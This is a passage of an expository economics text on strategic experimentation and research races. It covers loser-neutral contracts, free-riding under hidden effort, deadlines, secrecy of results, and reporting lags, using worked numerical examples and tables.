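In the middle row, the winner takes the whole gain from the innovation and the loser keeps its old income of 1. This race is efficient, though many people would also call it winner-take-all. The bottom row has excess effort because the loser also forfeits its old income. A patent on a product that opens a new market is closer to the middle row, and a patent on one that makes rivals' existing products worthless is closer to the bottom row.

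### Why neutrality for the losers is enough

Wu proves that efficient effort is a Markov perfect equilibrium if and only if G_l = 0, which means that

R_l = (s − π_l)/r.

The loser's immediate payoff must exactly offset any fall in its later income below the safe level. The efficient equilibrium is then the only equilibrium.

Suppose that G_l = 0. An agent that always takes the safe option then has a value of s whatever its rivals do, since even a rival's breakthrough leaves it with the equivalent of s, so no agent will accept less than s. At any belief above the common cutoff, the line for working rivals lies below s, so an agent with working rivals prefers full effort. If its rivals are resting, it is a lone agent above the lone agent's cutoff and again prefers full effort, so it doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

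If the last agent to stop did so below the cutoff, then just before stopping it would be giving up more income than its chance of success was worth, with no later gain to make up for the loss. Its value would be below s, so it would do better to stop sooner.

If G_l is positive, the lines cross above the planner's cutoff, and each agent would rather rest as the belief nears that cutoff, as in the free-riding game. If G_l is negative, the lone agent's cutoff is below the planner's, so an agent gains by continuing alone when everyone else stops for good at the planner's cutoff.

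These errors also occur in asymmetric equilibria. Wu shows that if losers benefit, work ends at the lone agent's cutoff in every Markov perfect equilibrium, as long as the agents cannot swap roles infinitely often. If losers suffer, work ends between the crossing belief and the lone agent's cutoff in every equilibrium where no agent works more at a lower belief.

The condition does not depend on the winner's reward. Suppose that the winner's immediate sum in the example rises from 2 to 4. If the loser's income is 1, both G_w and G rise from 4 to 6, and the agents and the planner all move their cutoff to 1/6. If the loser's income is 2, the agents' cutoff falls from 1/3 to 1/5, but the planner's falls to 1/6, so the agents still stop too early. A larger prize raises the value of a breakthrough by the same amount for the winner and the group, so it leads to more research without eliminating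 free-riding.

The condition does not depend on the number of agents either, though that number affects how far equilibrium is from the planner's choice. Suppose a third agent joins the race in which losers are ruined, and the payoffs of winning and losing stay the same. The agents still stop at a belief between 1/6 and 1/5, since those bounds depend only on G_w and G_l. But a breakthrough now ruins two losers, so G falls from 4 to 3 and the planner stops at 1/3 instead of 1/4.

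### Contracts that share the reward

If the agents or a regulator can redistribute the reward after a breakthrough, they can make losing neutral. Wu studies contracts that reserve a fraction x of the immediate sums and a fraction y of the later income for the winner, and divide the rest equally among all N agents, including the winner. A loser then receives the equivalent of a permanent income of

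(1 − x)rR/N + (1 − y)Π/N,

which Wu calls the guarantee. The contract leads to efficient effort if and only if the guarantee equals s.

In the example R = 2 and Π = 4, so the guarantee, (1 − x) + 2(1 − y), must equal 1. One solution, shown in the middle row of the table, gives the winner the whole immediate sum and reserves half of the later income for the winner (x = 1, y = 1/2). Another splits the immediate sum equally and gives the winner all the later income (x = 0, y = 1). The loser then receives 1 at once and nothing afterwards, which is worth as much to it as an income of 1 forever.

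Equal shares of everything cannot be efficient. Each agent's share of the later income alone is Π/N, which is more than s by assumption, so losers are better off than under the safe option. In the example, equal shares would give each agent 1 at once and an income of 2, whoever succeeded. A lone agent's gain would then be only 2, and it would stop at a belief of 1/2, which is the starting belief, so nobody would begin.

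Giving everything to the winner causes the opposite problem, because the guarantee is then zero. Wu's example of a correction involves a regulator of pharmaceutical research. Firms keep their research spending secret, but the regulator learns who has won when it approves the drug. The winner then pays each loser (s − π_l)/r, which Wu compares to "participation trophies". In the race that ruins the loser, a payment of 1 lowers the winner's gain from 5 to 4 and raises the loser's from −1 to 0, and both firms then stop at 1/4.

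The regulator in this scheme does not need to know when the research began, how much each firm spent or what the firms believed. With x = 1, it can set y = 1 − Ns/Π without knowing λ or r. It must know the safe income, and with transfers it must also know how much income the losers have lost, which they have an incentive to exaggerate.

Wu shows that the same condition gives efficient effort, as the only equilibrium, even when agents cannot see one another's effort and observe only whether someone has succeeded. Strategies then depend on time, because there is no longer a shared belief that everyone can observe. In the example, both agents work full time until time 0.55 and then stop. An agent that secretly rested before then would know that less work had been done than its rival thought, so it would be more optimistic than its rival about the project and have even more reason to work.

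Sometimes nobody can tell who made the breakthrough, or it would be impolite to ask. Wu's example is two mathematicians working together on a theorem that carries a prize. They can split the reward in proportion to each agent's effort at the moment of the breakthrough, instead of using a winner's share. If a breakthrough occurs in a short interval, the probability that agent i made it is k_i/K, agent i's share of total effort, so paying by effort gives each agent the same expected reward as paying by results.

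If the two agents in the example use the contract with x = 1 and y = 1/2 in this form, both are working full time when the breakthrough comes. Each then receives 1 at once and an income of 2, the same as under equal shares. But equal shares are not guaranteed, because an agent that was resting at the breakthrough would receive nothing at once and an income of only 1. That possibility keeps both working until 1/4.

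Agents have to observe effort at the moment of success, but not earlier effort. Wu suggests that computer manufacturers who jointly finance a semiconductor start-up could divide the rights to its chip according to their investments on the day it succeeds.

A designer may also want as much innovation as possible, however much effort that takes from the contestants. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) finds that if the contest announces every success immediately, the designer should give the whole prize to the first to succeed. This fits the running example, where agents do more work in total when the loser gets nothing than when losing is neutral. But a designer who also controls what the contestants learn about each other can sometimes do better by keeping successes secret and sharing the prize equally.

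### How exact the payment has to be

Neutrality requires an exact equality, so almost any real set of payoffs will violate it. The next table shows how much this matters in the example, again with a total income of 4 after the breakthrough.

| Loser's income | Belief at which work stops | Each agent's value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 to 1/5 | 1.179 to 1.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 to 0.222 | 1.188 to 1.191 |
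| 1 | 0.250 | 1.192 |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 1.186 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1.147 |

A contract that sets the loser's income half a unit too high or too low lowers each agent's payoff by at most about 0.006. Removing half of the loser's windfall in the free-riding game recovers more than four fifths of the loss. An approximate contract is therefore nearly as good as an exact one here, and the losses grow steeply only when losing becomes much more attractive than the safe income.

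The restriction to constant returns is more serious. In the race with a prize of 10 and a running cost of k²/2, a losing firm gets nothing but also gives up no safe income, so G_l = 0. Yet the two firms worked far harder than they would have if they had cooperated.

The two results differ because Wu's condition compares losing with the safe option, while a loser gives up its place in the race. In the efficient version of the running example, an agent's value is 1.192 at the start and falls to 1 if its rival succeeds. The rival ignores this loss, but that does not distort its effort, because the planner wants both agents at full effort and neither can do more. When the belief reaches 1/4, where the agents do have a decision to make, the value of staying in the race has fallen to 1, so a rival's success no longer causes a loss. When marginal cost rises with effort, the agents choose their effort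 at every belief, including those where a rival's success would greatly reduce their value, and they work too hard throughout.

Differences in ability cause a similar problem. Suppose one agent succeeds at rate 1 on a good project and the other at rate 0.8, losing is neutral for both, and a breakthrough brings a total gain of 4. The stronger agent stops when the belief that the project is good falls to 1/4, as the planner would want. The weaker one works until 1/(0.8 × 4) = 0.31, but the planner would stop it at 0.46. Between those two beliefs, the weaker agent's success would end the stronger agent's still valuable chance to succeed, and its failures make the stronger agent give up sooner. The weaker agent's extra work lowers the pair's joint gain over the safe income from 0.336 to 0.317.

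Differences in resources are easier to handle. Wu lets agents have different amounts of equally productive effort to spend and finds that efficiency requires a guarantee proportional to those amounts. An agent with twice the resources gives up twice the safe income when it works full time, so it must end up with twice as much if it loses.

### When the alternative leads to the same prize

In Das and Klein's race between two methods, a winner-take-all patent harms the loser, yet equally able firms still behave efficiently. This does not contradict Wu's theorem, because in their model a firm that abandons the innovative method keeps competing for the same prize instead of taking a safe income that is independent of its rival.

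Consider what one firm does to the other by moving a unit of effort from the established method to the innovative one. The other firm has a value of u, and a rival's success leaves it with 1 − α. Its value per unit of time changes by

(λp − λ₀)(1 − α − u) − λp(1 − p)u′.

The harm of losing, 1 − α − u, is weighted by the difference between the two methods' success rates, which is zero at the belief λ₀/λ, where a cartel would switch methods. The value curve is also flat there, so the second term is zero too. At this belief, the firm's choice of method therefore has no effect on its rival, however much the rival would lose if beaten.

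In Wu's game, an agent that moves a unit of effort from the safe option to the project creates successes that would not otherwise occur. At the belief where the planner stops, the rival's value is s and its value function is flat, so the effect on the rival is λp·G_l, with nothing to offset it.

The two effects can be compared at a belief of 1/4, where the planner stops in each race. In the race that ruins the loser, an agent that works instead of resting exposes its rival to a loss of 1 at a rate of 1/4, which is an expected loss of 0.25 per unit of time. The agent itself expects to gain 5/4 − 1 = 0.25, so it keeps working even though the pair gains nothing. In the race between two methods, with λ = 1, λ₀ = 1/4 and a winner-take-all patent, each firm's value at that belief is 1/6, and a rival's success would reduce it to zero. But the rival succeeds at a rate of 1/4 with either method, so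 the expected loss is the same whichever it uses.

Away from a belief of 1/4, a firm's change of method affects its rival. At 0.3, a firm that uses the innovative method gains 0.026 per unit of time and its rival loses 0.024, mostly because the firm's failures make the rival more pessimistic. At 0.2, the firm would lose 0.042 by using the method and the rival would gain 0.008. The two effects add up to a cartel's gain from the change, which is positive above 1/4 and negative below it, so the effect on the firm itself is always the larger. The firm therefore makes the choice that is best for the pair even though it ignores its rival.

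Whether a race will have too much research therefore depends partly on what a firm would do with its laboratory if it gave up on the risky project. A firm that switches to another way of treating Alzheimer's disease is still in the same race, and how much its rivals would lose by being beaten has little influence on its choice. Leaving the field, as Pfizer did, is more like taking the safe option. A firm that leaves lowers the chance that anyone will succeed, so the efficiency of its decision depends on whether its rivals would have gained or lost from its success.

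## When rivals' effort is hidden

In most of the races so far, agents could watch one another work. Partners in a joint project often cannot. Hörner and Skrzypacz give the example of collaborators in different places who share an online folder. Each sees at once when somebody has solved the problem, but not how many hours anyone has spent on it. Silence then has two explanations: the problem may be insoluble, or the others may not have tried very hard. (The reverse case, with visible effort and hidden results, raises different difficulties.)

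### A joint project

In Bonatti and Hörner's *Collaborating* (2011), each agent bears the cost of their own effort, but the first success ends the project and gives every agent the same gain V over the safe option, whoever made it. The project is otherwise the same as before.

In the original running example, a breakthrough was worth 3 to the agent that made it and 1 to the other. If a breakthrough is instead worth 3 to both, a lone agent still stops when its belief falls to s/(λV) = 1/3. A planner counts a joint gain of 6, so it keeps both agents at full effort until the belief falls to 1/6.

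Suppose an agent can do a small piece of work now or an instant dt later. Working now brings forward an expected net gain of λpV − s, which is worth r(λpV − s)dt. Waiting has a different advantage. With probability λpJ dt the others succeed in the meantime, and the agent gets V without paying s for its own piece of work. The agent is indifferent when

r(λpV − s) = λpJs.

In a symmetric equilibrium J = (N − 1)k, so each agent's effort is

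k = r(λpV − s) / [(N − 1)λps].

The agent would postpone its own work if the others worked harder than this, and would work at once if they worked less. In the example, k = 3 − 1/p, which falls from 1 at the starting belief of 1/2 to 0 at 1/3.

Combining this rule with the law for the odds gives effort as a function of time. Let Ω₀ be the odds against the project at the start and Ω₁ = λV/s − 1 the odds at which a lone agent would stop. While nobody succeeds,

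k(t) = [μΩ₁/(N − 1)] / {1 + [Ω₀/(Ω₁ − Ω₀)] × exp(NrΩ₁t/(N − 1))},

provided that this is never more than 1, the most an agent can do. For the two agents in the example Ω₀ = 1 and Ω₁ = 2, so k(t) = 2/(1 + e^(4t)). Effort falls to 0.54 by time 0.25 and to 0.04 by time 1.

As in Keller and colleagues' game, effort falls but never stops, because at any belief above 1/3 an agent would gain by continuing alone. Here effort shrinks in proportion to the belief's distance from 1/3 rather than the square of that distance, so the agents slow down less sharply. In the example, effort eventually halves every 0.17 units of time.

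Each agent's value at the start is 1.367, compared with 1.482 under the planner. If both worked full time until 1/3, it would be 1.392. Most of the loss therefore comes from doing too little work in total, and about a fifth from procrastination.

### What a secret shirker believes

As in Wu's race with hidden effort, an agent that secretly rests becomes more optimistic than its partner. Suppose one of the two agents secretly does nothing until time 0.25. By then its partner has done 0.19 units of work and, assuming the shirker has done the same, holds a belief of 0.406. The shirker knows that only 0.19 units were done in total, so its belief is 0.453.

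Since the partner's effort follows the original plan, the shirker strictly prefers to work. It does best to exert full effort until it has made up the missing work, at about time 0.54, after which the two agents hold the same beliefs again. An agent that secretly worked too much would become more pessimistic than its partner and reduce its effort. Because agents correct their own departures from the plan, they are willing to choose intermediate levels of effort without randomising.

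### When partners can watch each other

If the partners see each other's effort, they share one belief even after someone shirks. That belief is more optimistic than it would have been if the shirker had worked, and more optimistic partners work more. Shirking therefore has a reward that it lacks when effort is hidden, so equilibrium effort is lower.

In the example, the symmetric Markov equilibrium with observed effort has

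k(p) = 3p − 1 − (1 − p) ln[2p/(1 − p)].

Each agent had this gain over the safe income during the slowdown in Keller and colleagues' game. The table compares the two equilibria with the planner's path until someone succeeds.

| Belief | Each agent's effort, hidden | Time reached, hidden | Each agent's effort, observed | Time reached, observed | Time reached, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
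| 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 3.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.005 | 10.6 | 0.29 |
| 1/3 | 0 | never | 0 | never | 0.35 |
| 1/6 | 0 | never | 0 | never | 0.80 |

Partners who can watch each other eventually do the same total amount of work, but so slowly that each one's value at the start is only 1.153, barely more than a lone agent's 1.125. This comparison assumes Markov strategies. Partners who respond to past conduct could punish shirkers they observe, which is presumably the purpose of monitoring in most real teams.

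Hidden effort also speeds up the original game, where only the agent that makes a breakthrough receives the immediate payoff. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, note that the unique symmetric equilibrium then has every agent working full time until the lone agent's cutoff. In the running example, each agent's value is 1.177 when effort is hidden and 1.147 when it is observed. Agents do as well with hidden effort as in the best equilibrium in which they watch each other and punish shirking.

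Agents in the race do not procrastinate, because a rival's success gives them a reason to regret having waited. The success shows that the project was good, so an agent that waited gave up an average of 2 from a unit of work to save 1. In the joint project, an agent that waited has saved 1 and lost nothing if its partner succeeds.

In both games, agents together experiment no more than a lone agent would. Curello (2021), in *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, finds the same limit when agents innovate repeatedly and their effort is hidden. Increasing total experimentation requires changing the rewards, as Wu's contracts do without anyone having to observe effort.

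### More partners, longer waits

At any given belief, total effort falls as the team grows, as it did during the slowdown in Keller and colleagues' game. In the next table, the initial belief is 1/2 and every agent gains 3 from success. Every team has a 1/2 chance of discovering a good project.

| Agents | Total effort at the start | Average wait for a success, if one comes | Value per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
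| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.367 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.418 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 1.472 |

A second agent speeds the project up here only because a lone agent cannot put in more than one unit of effort. Each agent after the second lengthens the wait, and three agents take longer than one. But each agent is better off in a larger team, because it does a smaller share of the work and still gains 3 from success. An outsider who wants the result soon therefore has reason to prefer a team of two to a team of eight.

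### Deadlines

An agent procrastinates only if it can postpone its work to a later date. If the two partners commit to abandoning the project at time 0.305, both work full time from the start, because an agent that waits has little time left in which its partner might succeed or it might catch up. This is the longest deadline that has this effect, and in the example it is also the best one. If the deadline were 0.5, the partners would first procrastinate as before, with their effort falling to 0.30 by time 0.43, and then work full time until the deadline.

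The best deadline raises each partner's value only from 1.367 to 1.368. The partners work faster, but their chance of discovering a good project drops from 50 to 46 per cent. At the deadline, their belief that the project is good is 0.352, and each would still like to continue. A deadline that they expect to extend would therefore have no effect, and even a binding one does not address the larger problem, which is that they do too little work in total.

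Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, reach a similar conclusion for two partners who know that success is possible. The partners put in little effort while the deadline is far away and full effort when it is near. A unique finite deadline maximises their expected payoff. They can also conceal a success, which gives them another reason to delay.

Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, studies hidden effort with quadratic costs on projects that need an unknown total amount of work. Effort always rises just before the deadline, even on the path that is best for the team, because agents accept the higher cost of fitting the remaining work into less time. A late rush therefore does not show that the team has wasted time. The inefficiency is in cumulative effort, which in equilibrium is at or below the efficient level at every date.

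Külpmann also finds that procrastination depends on the kind of project. In Bonatti and Hörner's joint project, unsuccessful work makes everyone less optimistic. But if each unit of work makes the next more likely to succeed, an agent who works now encourages their partners to work later, which partly offsets free-riding. Small teams suit the first kind of project and larger teams the second.

Another kind of commitment can achieve the planner's outcome when effort is observed. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that this outcome becomes an equilibrium of Keller and colleagues' game if agents can never return to the project after leaving it. An agent that leaves can no longer profit from the others' discoveries, so it has no reason to leave earlier than the planner would want.

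### When the news is a breakdown

In their 2016 article, Bonatti and Hörner study bad news instead of good news. Firms adopt a new technology, such as a medical device or a drilling method, that may have a dangerous flaw. Every firm learns of any breakdown, but none sees how much the others use the technology. Firms grow more confident that the technology is good until a breakdown occurs, and then they all abandon it. As before, there is no rivalry over payoffs.

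Suppose an established technology costs 1 per unit of time. A new one costs nothing if it is good, but if it is bad, it breaks down at rate 1, and each breakdown costs 2. There are two firms, and the discount rate is 1. A lone firm adopts the new technology if it believes this technology is good with probability at least 1/3, and a planner has both firms adopt it if that probability is at least 1/4. These are the same cutoffs as in the original example.

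When the starting belief is 3/8, no pair of fixed adoption dates is an equilibrium. If one firm adopts at once, the other prefers to watch for 0.105 units of time, until its belief has risen to 0.4. But then the first firm would prefer to let the second adopt before it and adopt only at 0.21. If each kept waiting for the other, neither would learn anything, and at some point a firm would do better to adopt immediately.

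Unlike firms in a race for a breakthrough, these firms cannot settle on partial use of the new technology. A firm that secretly uses it a little more than planned, and has no breakdown, becomes more optimistic than its rival and wants to use it even more. Each firm's best reply is therefore to use only the old technology until some date and only the new one afterwards.

Bonatti and Hörner prove that the game has a unique symmetric equilibrium, in which the firms choose these dates at random. In the example, for t before 0.405, the probability that a firm has not yet adopted by time t is (6 − 2e^t)/5. A firm thus adopts immediately with probability 0.2, between then and 0.405 with probability 0.2, and at 0.405 with probability 0.6.

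The firms come to disagree although they started with the same belief and have seen the same public news. If there has been no breakdown by time 0.405, a firm that adopted at the start has a belief of 0.5, because its own experience has been good. A firm that has only waited has a belief of 0.4. It cannot tell whether the lack of breakdowns means that the technology is safe or that its rival has not been using it.

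Each firm's expected cost is 0.875, compared with 1 if nobody adopts and 0.833 under the planner. When effort is hidden, the equilibrium cost is the same for any number of firms, because adding firms only makes them all wait longer.

If the firms can see each other's choices, they no longer randomise in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. Each firm starts by devoting 0.66 of its effort to the new technology and reaches full use after about 0.07 units of time, when the belief is 0.4. Its expected cost is 0.836, so visibility removes almost all of the loss. Firms are also willing to start at beliefs down to 0.284, whereas none starts below 1/3 when choices are hidden.

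Visible effort helps when firms learn from breakdowns, because the absence of a breakdown is encouraging. If a firm openly uses the technology without a breakdown, its rival becomes more optimistic and uses it more, which benefits the first firm. A firm that openly holds back keeps its rival cautious and suffers as a result. In a race for a breakthrough, open work without success discourages rivals, while openly holding back keeps them hopeful and working. When effort is hidden, a firm's choices cannot influence its rivals in either way. Secrecy therefore removes a punishment for free-riding when firms learn from breakdowns, and a reward for it when they learn from breakthroughs.

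Some remedies do not require the firms to see each other's choices. Bonatti and Hörner show that a mediator who privately advises each firm when to start can improve on independent randomising by making the firms' start dates slightly more alike. They also report that mutual insurance can restore the planner's outcome, whether or not the firms observe one another. In the example, a firm that suffers the first breakdown should receive 1/3 from its rival, which is a sixth of its loss. Like the stake in Wu's betting pool, this payment removes any reason for either firm to wait for its rival to go first.

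## When rivals' failures are hidden or arrive late

Partners in the joint project saw every success immediately but could not see each other's effort. In a race between firms, effort is often visible and results are hidden. A firm can see that a competitor has hired chemists and enrolled patients in a trial, but it cannot see the results. If the competitor carries on, it may have found something, or it may not have given up yet.

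### Visible work, hidden results

Renault and colleagues analyse this case, which Hörner and Skrzypacz had described as largely unsolved. Two agents, A and B, take turns, with A moving first in each round. On its turn, an agent either takes a safe income s or gives it up to try the project once. Each trial of a good project pays h with probability λ. Agents discount payoffs by a factor δ per round. Each agent sees the other's choices but not the other's payoffs.

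If the results were public, then in any Nash equilibrium the agents would stop after a total of N* failed trials, as many as a lone agent would make. The planner would stop after N** failed trials, where N** is at least N*.

Let s = 1, λ = 1/2, h = 4 and δ = 0.8, so that a good project still earns g = λh = 2 per trial. The starting belief is 0.34. One failed trial lowers it to 0.205, and a second lowers it to 0.114. A lone agent stops experimenting once the belief is below 0.25, and the planner stops once it is below 0.16. With public results, the agents therefore make one trial between them, while the planner would have them make two.

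With hidden results, the agents also make two trials. A tries and fails. B has seen the trial but not the failure, so its belief is still 0.34. B will learn A's result at A's next turn anyway, which makes its own trial less useful, but B is willing to try at any belief above 1/3, so it does. A then takes the safe option, which an agent that had succeeded would never do, so B learns that A failed. If B's own trial also failed, B stops.

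| | Failed trials before work ends | A's gain over the safe income | B's gain over the safe income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public results, with A making the trial | 1 | 0.072 | 0.170 |
| Hidden results | 2 | 0.126 | 0.140 |
| Planner | 2 | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The gains are in income per round, scaled so that knowing from the start that the project is good is worth 1. Secrecy raises the number of trials to the efficient level here, and B does as well as it would under the planner. A does slightly worse because it learns of a success by B one round late.

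A might be tempted to hide its failure by making a second trial, so that B would think A had succeeded and keep working. Suppose A's belief after failing is 0.23. Another trial costs A 0.108, net of its immediate expected return, and the chance of a success that A could go on exploiting is worth only 0.092, so A should stop if the trial doesn't affect B. But if it also leads B to make one more trial, A gains another 0.037, which makes pretending worthwhile. The costs and benefits balance at a belief of 0.208, which Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cutoff. In the example, A's belief after one failure is 0.205, below the cutoff, so A stops instead of hiding its failure.

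At a starting belief of 0.36, A's belief would fall to 0.22 after a failure, and A would want to pretend it had succeeded. If the agents expected work to end after one failed trial, as it would with public results, B would take a second trial by A as proof of success and join in. A would then make the second trial even after a failure, so the expectation cannot hold in equilibrium. Any equilibrium without randomising therefore has at least two trials. This resembles the encouragement effect of Bolton and Harris, except that persistence that might reflect good news is enough to keep the others working, even when there is no good news.

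Renault and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium with hidden results, the agents make at least N* failed trials before they stop. An agent that can't see its rival's results must allow for the possibility that the rival has succeeded, so it is never more pessimistic than it would be with public results, when it would know that all trials so far had failed. But if the rival is expected to persist whatever the results of its trials, its persistence reveals nothing about those results, and the agent's own failures eventually make it give up.

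Stronger results hold for equilibria in which agents do not randomise and their beliefs are "reasonable", meaning that an agent who sees its rival return to the safe option concludes that the rival's earlier trials failed. If the starting belief is above the lone-agent cutoff, the number of failed trials then lies between N** − 2 and 2N**. The lower bound holds because an unsuccessful agent above the encouragement cutoff would gain by continuing to experiment, and this cutoff is never more than two failures away from the planner's. The upper bound holds because each agent knows its own failures and stops after about N** of them, whatever its rival does. For some parameters, an equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to 2N** failed trials, so secrecy can lead to far too much experimentation as well as correct too little.

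The prospect of seeing a rival's results can make agents work even more. Suppose both work for a fixed number of rounds, after which only an agent that has succeeded continues. Neither learns anything from the other until those rounds end, when each sees all of its rival's results at once. An agent that leaves early misses this information, so it may keep working well below the lone-agent cutoff. Renault and colleagues find Nash equilibria of this kind with about 2.3 times the planner's number of trials. These equilibria depend on an agent responding to any departure from the plan by working on the project for ever, which the requirement of reasonable beliefs rules out.

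The bounds in the comparison with the planner don't cover randomised behaviour, but for some starting beliefs, no equilibrium with reasonable beliefs exists unless the agents randomise. The comparison also depends on the agents acting in separate rounds. In continuous time, an agent could switch back and forth in a fraction of an instant and so reveal its results to its rival without losing any payoff. Heidhues, Rady and Strack let agents in a similar game talk freely and found that the efficient amount of experimentation is attainable if the agents start out optimistic enough.

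### Results that arrive after a lag

Even firms that keep no secrets can be unaware of how one another's work is going if results take years. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, give the example of the search for planets outside the solar system. A doctoral student who joined it in the early 1980s risked learning that there was nothing to find, or that another team was about to announce a discovery. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate under Michel Mayor, a decade of failure had made success look less likely but had also driven many competitors away. Queloz and Mayor found the first such planet in 1995 and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

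In the model, a new investor arrives at each moment and decides, once, how much of one unit of effort to put into the project. Effort costs s per unit, and its result appears only after a lag Δ. The first success to appear ends the race. The investor who made it gets G, and everyone else gets nothing.

An investor at time t succeeds in time only if two conditions hold. The project must be good, and none of the work still in progress may succeed first. The public belief p(t) gives the probability of the first condition. It reflects only effort made before t − Δ, because later results are not yet in. If the project is good, the chance that all the work in progress fails is exp(−λ × effort made during the last Δ). Klein and colleagues call the product of the two probabilities the attractiveness of investing:

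a(t) = p(t) × exp(−λ × effort made between t − Δ and t).

A unit of effort then brings an expected λG·e^(−rΔ)·a(t), because the reward comes Δ later, and costs s. The investor puts in full effort if a(t) exceeds

a* = s·e^(rΔ)/(λG),

none if a(t) is below a*, and is indifferent if the two are equal. An investor with no competitors has a(t) = p(t), so a* is also the single investor's cutoff belief.

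In the version of the running example where a rival's success leaves the losers neither better nor worse off, λ = r = s = 1 and G = 4. Without a lag, the cutoff belief is 1/4. With a lag of half a unit of time, it rises to e^(0.5)/4 = 0.412 because discounting shrinks the reward. An investor who starts with a belief of 1/2 should still invest.

### Why investment stops and starts again

At the starting belief of 1/2, the earliest investors face hardly any competition and put in full effort. No results are in yet, so the belief stays at 1/2, but the amount of work in progress grows. By time 0.193, the probability that all of it fails, if the project is good, is 0.824, and attractiveness has dropped to the cutoff, 0.5 × 0.824 = 0.412. No one else invests until the first results appear at time 0.5.

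Each failure that comes in has two effects on attractiveness. It removes a competitor, which raises attractiveness at the rate λ times the effort made Δ ago, and it lowers the belief, which reduces attractiveness at 1 − p(t) times that rate. The removal of the competitor matters more, and the net gain is λp(t) times the old effort. New effort k(t) reduces attractiveness at the rate λk(t). Attractiveness therefore stays at the cutoff if

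k(t) = p(t) × k(t − Δ).

If attractiveness rose above the cutoff, everyone would invest and push it back down. If it fell below, nobody would invest and it would stop falling. Each later wave of investment is therefore a smaller copy of the one before. The pauses between waves are equally long, because nobody invests now if nobody invested half a unit of time ago.

| Wave | Time | Effort of each investor | Total effort in the wave | Belief once all its results are in |
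|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.19 | 1 | 0.193 | 0.452 |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.50 falling to 0.45 | 0.092 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 1.00 to 1.19 | 0.23 falling to 0.19 | 0.040 | 0.419 |
| 4 | 1.50 to 1.69 | 0.10 falling to 0.08 | 0.017 | 0.415 |

An investor who arrives at time 0.3 stays out, while one who arrives at time 0.6 takes part even though they are more pessimistic. Klein and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the uneven research spending economists observe in firms.

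Investors take breaks only when the lag is long relative to their optimism, that is, when their starting belief is below a*·e^(λΔ). In the example this threshold is 0.68, and investors are idle 61 per cent of the time. With half the lag, the cutoff is 0.321 and the threshold 0.412, so investors who start at 1/2 never pause. Their effort eventually falls below 1 and then keeps decreasing.

### The right total at the wrong times

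Klein and colleagues compare these investors with a funding agency that pays for all the effort and receives the prize. The agency invests the same total as the investors do in equilibrium. Somebody who waited until all results were in could profit from one more attempt only while the belief is above a*, so the agency and the investors both work until the belief approaches a*. In the example, this takes a total effort of ln(0.588/0.412) = 0.355, compared with 1.10 in the same race without a lag. The reduction is efficient because late rewards are worth less.

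The equilibrium still wastes effort, because investors don't wait when they should. An investor at time 0.15 knows that several attempts are in progress and that some of its effort may duplicate theirs. The agency could postpone this investor's effort until the earlier results were in, and save the cost if one was a success. The investor has only one chance, so it goes ahead if its expected payoff is positive.

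Investors expect to break even from time 0.193 onwards, so the agency's payoff from the equilibrium is what it would get from the first wave alone, 0.0187. If the agency instead stopped the first wave at 0.12, waited for results, and ran a second wave at full effort from 0.50 to 0.63, its payoff would be 0.0193, about 3 per cent higher. Further waves could add to that. Effort also rises and falls under the agency's best plan. Klein and colleagues prove that if there is any lag, no optimal plan has steadily decreasing effort.

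Without a lag, no work is ever in progress, so attractiveness equals the belief. Every investor puts in full effort until the belief reaches s/(λG), as the agency would want. Their choices match the agency's for much the same reason as in Wu's race with neutral losers. An investor who acts only once cannot free-ride on later results, and one investor's success doesn't harm others whose chance has already passed. All the inefficiency in this model therefore comes from the lag.

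Klein and colleagues vary three assumptions. If investors know only the range within which the lag lies, breaks still occur when the lag is long enough, but they get shorter and eventually stop. If the cost of effort is quadratic, investors never pause completely, though their effort still rises and falls for lags of intermediate length. If investors can choose when to make their one investment, groups of them invest together at the start and, if the lag is long enough, at intervals of Δ after that. Each group is large enough that everybody expects to break even, so early investors no longer make the profits they made in the original model.

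### Dead ends and successes that firms keep secret

Firms may also have a reason to hide failures permanently, because a competitor working on a hopeless project is not competing elsewhere. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, analyse two firms that start on a risky line of research and can switch once to a safe line with a smaller, certain prize. On each line, the first firm to succeed takes the prize. Work on the risky line ends in either a valuable discovery, which is public, or proof of a dead end, which only the firm that found it can see. Neither firm sees which line the other is working on.

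A planner would have both firms work on the risky line until one of them learned the answer, then share it and move both to the safe line. In equilibrium, a firm that finds a dead end says nothing and moves to the safe line alone. Its rival may then spend months on a line the first firm knows is worthless, which is more effort than the planner would choose.

The rival's silence also discourages firms from working on a line that may be good. Let λ′ be the rival's rate of discovery, which in this model is the same for good discoveries and dead ends. If the line is good, the chance of hearing nothing until time t is e^(−λ′t). If it is a dead end, silence is more likely, (1 + λ′t)e^(−λ′t), because the rival may have found this out and not yet succeeded on the safe line. Bayes' rule gives

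belief after silence = p / [1 + (1 − p)λ′t],

where p is the starting belief. The slower of the two firms learns more from silence, since its rival would probably have found something by now. At some point it abandons the risky line although neither firm may have learned anything, which is too little effort.

Akcigit and Liu's 2013 working paper puts numbers from the pharmaceutical industry into the model. The starting belief is 1/6, and the faster firm makes discoveries at a rate of 6.5 per cent a month. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's belief falls to about 6 per cent and it switches. The two firms together do 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 under the planner, and secrecy loses 12 to 13 per cent of the achievable profit. Repeated dead ends account for almost all of this loss. Akcigit and Liu warn that early switching would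 matter more if the calculation included consumers, who wait longer for the drug.

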